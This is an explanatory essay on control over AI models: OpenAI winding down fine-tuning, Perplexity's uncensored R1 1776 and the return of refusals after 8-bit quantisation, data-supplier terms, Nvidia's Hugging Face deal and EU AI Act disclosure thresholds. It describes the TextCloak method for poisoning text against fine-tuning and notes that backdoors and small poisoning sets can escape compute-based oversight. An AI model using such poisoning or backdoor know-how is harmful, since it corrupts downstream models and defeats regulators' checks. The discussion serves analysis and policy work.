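OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that researchers used for many of the experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 7 May 2026, it stopped offering the service to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. From 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training runs until 6 January 2027.

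Models that developers have already fine-tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this on 14 October, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using an old model.

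A newspaper that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would keep its training pairs but lose the model trained on them. OpenAI recommends the newer GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. With self-serve fine-tuning closed, the newspaper would have to describe its house style in a prompt or train another company's model. A developer with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asks in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, whether the money and computing will go to waste.

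Researchers outside OpenAI will also be unable to repeat earlier fine-tuning experiments on GPT-4.1, unless the company makes exceptions. This matters because some effects, such as the persona produced by training on old bird names, were much stronger in GPT-4.1 than in open-weight models.

Google still offers supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Google Cloud lists summarising among the uses. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, customers can also have Google fine-tune open models such as Llama 3.1, either in full or with LoRA. Those customers depend less on Google, because anyone can download Llama and repeat the training elsewhere. Gemini customers have the same worry as GPT-4.1 customers. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone running a production service asks whether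 their fine-tuned models will stop working when Google shuts down Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A provider can also cut off a particular customer. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it would withdraw its models from Cursor, a programming tool, starting in November 2026. SpaceX had bought Cursor's parent company, and OpenAI said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to its contract, a dispute in which Cursor's users had no part.

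### R1 1776

Open weights let other people change a model in ways its publisher would not. DeepSeek trained R1 under Chinese state constraints and released it in January 2025. When asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, R1 refused to answer or gave the Chinese government's position. A month later the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions about them.

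Much of the censorship seems to come from R1's later training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. V3 censored 13.4% of them. Because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censors, the test would miss any that only V3 censors. But the Taiwan benchmark gave a similar result in Chinese, where the older DeepSeek Chat scored 5 out of 10 and R1 scored 0. Rager and colleagues also found that the R1 version they tested contained information about topics it refused to discuss, so retraining didn't have to teach it all the facts from scratch.

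According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier that picked out 40,000 prompts about them. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reports that Perplexity said it used customers' prompts with their permission. Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 on prompts paired with answers, but it did not disclose where the answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

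Perplexity's Hugging Face page for the model, *R1 1776*, reports favourable results from the company's own tests, which used more than 1,000 examples and had people and language models judge the answers. It calls the model "fully uncensored" in effect and says it reasons about as well as the original.

Rager and colleagues independently tested a smaller version with 70 billion parameters. The retraining still worked at full precision. But when they used a copy that stored each parameter in 8 bits, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the model again gave refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

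Rounding may be the reason. Suppose fine-tuning moves a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503, but the compressed file stores values only in steps of 0.01. Both values become 0.50, and the change is lost. Nobody has shown that rounding was the cause, and the 671-billion-parameter version may behave differently. But users often run large models in compressed form, and Perplexity's page has listed 12 compressed versions of R1 1776, so anyone who relies on one should test that specific version.

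The 70-billion-parameter model started as Llama 3.3, from the American company Meta. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's answers, and it began refusing questions about Chinese politics. Perplexity then fine-tuned it to remove those refusals. Each company that retrained the model gained much of the control over what it would discuss, without repeating Meta's pre-training.

With R1 1776, control therefore passed downstream to Perplexity, but not to users in general. Perplexity decided which topics the retraining covered and what a good answer was. A newspaper that disagreed with those answers would need its own examples and enough hardware to retrain the model.

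### Sellers of data and limits on model output

The contract is the newspaper's best chance of finding out who wrote the summaries it bought and which articles the seller left out. It can require the seller to name its sources, explain how it selected the articles and say whether a model wrote any of the summaries.

A data supplier's position can change when its ownership changes, because it learns a good deal about what its customers are trying to build. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplied training data to several of Meta's competitors. OpenAI soon confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale AI.

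If the seller used a chat model to write the summaries, the model's terms of use may also matter. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI, and Google's terms for the Gemini API had a similar ban. A summariser used at one newspaper probably doesn't compete with ChatGPT. The terms also bind the seller, who accepted them, but don't automatically bind the newspaper that bought the text. The newspaper would have a weaker case if it later sold the summariser to other publishers.

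Licences for open-weight models differ on whether developers may use a model's output to train other models. Meta's Llama 3 licence prohibited using the model's output to improve other language models. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped the ban and instead required anyone who distributed a model improved in this way to begin its name with "Llama". DeepSeek explicitly allows training on R1's output.

These bans are hard to enforce, because it is rarely possible to tell from a good summary which model wrote it. Publishers may also see the bans as one-sided, since developers collected much of their own pre-training text from the web without asking its owners.

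### Text that resists training

The newspaper also owns text that others may want to train on. It can tell automated crawlers to stay away or reserve its rights in a licence, but these measures only work if developers comply. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to make text useless for fine-tuning while keeping it readable.

In one study, researchers trained a language model to rewrite the questions in a dataset and leave the answers alone. To score a batch of rewritten questions, they fine-tuned a trial model on it and measured how badly that model then did on clean questions. The rewriting model received a higher reward when the trial model did worse, and a penalty when its rewrites changed the meaning or read unnaturally.

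The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three of the six datasets, along with the average for all six.

| Fine-tuning data | School science | Medical exams | Reading comprehension | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 63.6% | 76.6% | 58.3% |
| Original text | 91.9% | 67.3% | 89.3% | 69.4% |
| Protected text | 37.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 51.7% |

On average, the model performed worse after fine-tuning on the protected text than it did without fine-tuning. But the science and medical questions account for about three-quarters of the total drop. Training on the protected text still improved performance on reading comprehension, the task closest to summarising.

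Diluting the protected text with clean text did little to weaken the protection. When protected text made up a fifth of the training data and clean text from a similar dataset made up the rest, accuracy on the science questions was 40.8%, compared with 91.2% without protected text. Full fine-tuning weakened the protection, as did switching to some other models. A Mistral model, for example, lost only 1.3 points on reading comprehension.

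Raters found the rewritten text almost as useful as the original, scoring it 2.91 out of 3 compared with 2.99. That wouldn't be good enough for a newspaper, because its editors can't let a program reword a minister's quotation, however close the meaning. We don't know how well the method would protect news articles, because the researchers didn't test any.

The method is a form of data poisoning carried out by the owner of the text. If the newspaper's seller had copied articles from a publisher that protects its text this way, the summariser might get worse and the engineer would not know why.

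### The owner of the hub

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which has not yet closed, would add another company to the pipeline. *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Nvidia promised to keep the site open to all and said developers would not have to use its hardware. The Indian Express reports the worry that Nvidia could keep this promise and still make models on the site run fastest on its own chips.

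NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may end without any action.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had made the promises about openness, resigned in November. In Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says his company will keep fighting for open-source AI. Mint gives the expected closing date as the first half of 2027, the same as before Huang's resignation. Huang returned after eleven days, according to *NVIDIA-Aktie und die Rückkehr von Jensen Huang* from the German news agency dpa-AFX.

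Owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia little of the four powers over a checkpoint that the newspaper has already downloaded. It would influence what people find and download next, through search rankings, hosting rules and support for particular file formats. Nvidia says more than 200,000 companies use the site, so small changes could affect many of them. The newspaper can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copy of the checkpoint. But if its software fetches the file from Hugging Face every time it starts, the site's owner can withdraw access.

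### What EU law makes providers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if they release the model's weights. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission's template for training-data summaries covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training. Providers list the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied the most text, normally the top tenth of the domains they collected from. They also state whether they used licensed, user or machine-generated data. The summary doesn't list individual documents, so the newspaper could learn from it that its website was a major source for a model, but not whether a particular article was used. For the same reason, the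 summary wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents scattered over the web.

The Act also requires providers to have a policy for respecting copyright opt-outs under EU law. This gives the newspaper a legal way to keep its articles out of training without rewriting them. It still has to find out when a developer ignores the opt-out.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, one sign that a model is general-purpose is that it can generate text and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. BART's pre-training took about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a twentieth of that threshold, if each of its four billion passages had 512 tokens.

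Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change is significant. As an indication of significance, the guidelines compare the computation used for the change with the computation used for the original model:

$$C_{\text{change}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

The new provider's duties cover only the change, so its summary would describe only the added data. The Commission can revise its guidelines without new legislation, so anyone near the threshold should check the current version.

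Most fine-tuners fall far below the threshold. Computation grows with the number of tokens, so a checkpoint trained on a trillion tokens would need about 333 billion more to reach it. If the newspaper made five passes over 2,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens each, it would process 10 million tokens, about 1/33,000 of that amount.

### Whether computation is the right measure

The amount of computation used in training has advantages as a legal test. Developers can estimate it before they start, regulators can check the estimate, and small organisations avoid paperwork they could hardly manage. It is also a reasonable sign of new capabilities, which usually require a lot of training.

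The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor sign of how much a model's behaviour has changed. The further training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computation as pre-training. Perplexity used even less, relative to pre-training, when it fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 examples to make R1 1776. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which would put the threshold for having to describe the fine-tuning data at about $1.3 \times 10^{24}$. Even if every example had 10,000 tokens and used all 671 billion parameters, one pass would take about 1/800 of that threshold. So a company can reverse what a model says about Tiananmen Square without coming near the threshold, and an attacker who needs only ten examples would use even less computation.

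The test also works badly when a model is fine-tuned repeatedly by different people. If ten people fine-tune a model in turn, each starting from the version the previous person published, all ten can stay below the threshold, and the final user may find no description of any of their data.

Regulators could measure the change in behaviour directly, for example with the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on ordinary inputs. That would detect the change in R1 1776 if the inputs included questions about China, but ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal a backdoor. This measure would also be harder to check than a count of operations.

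The number of people who use a model seems a better test than computation for deciding who must describe their training data. A short description of 40,000 examples is not much work, and Perplexity's page recorded 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in a single month. Regulators would have to count more than downloads, though, because the newspaper's readers see its summariser's output every day without downloading the model.
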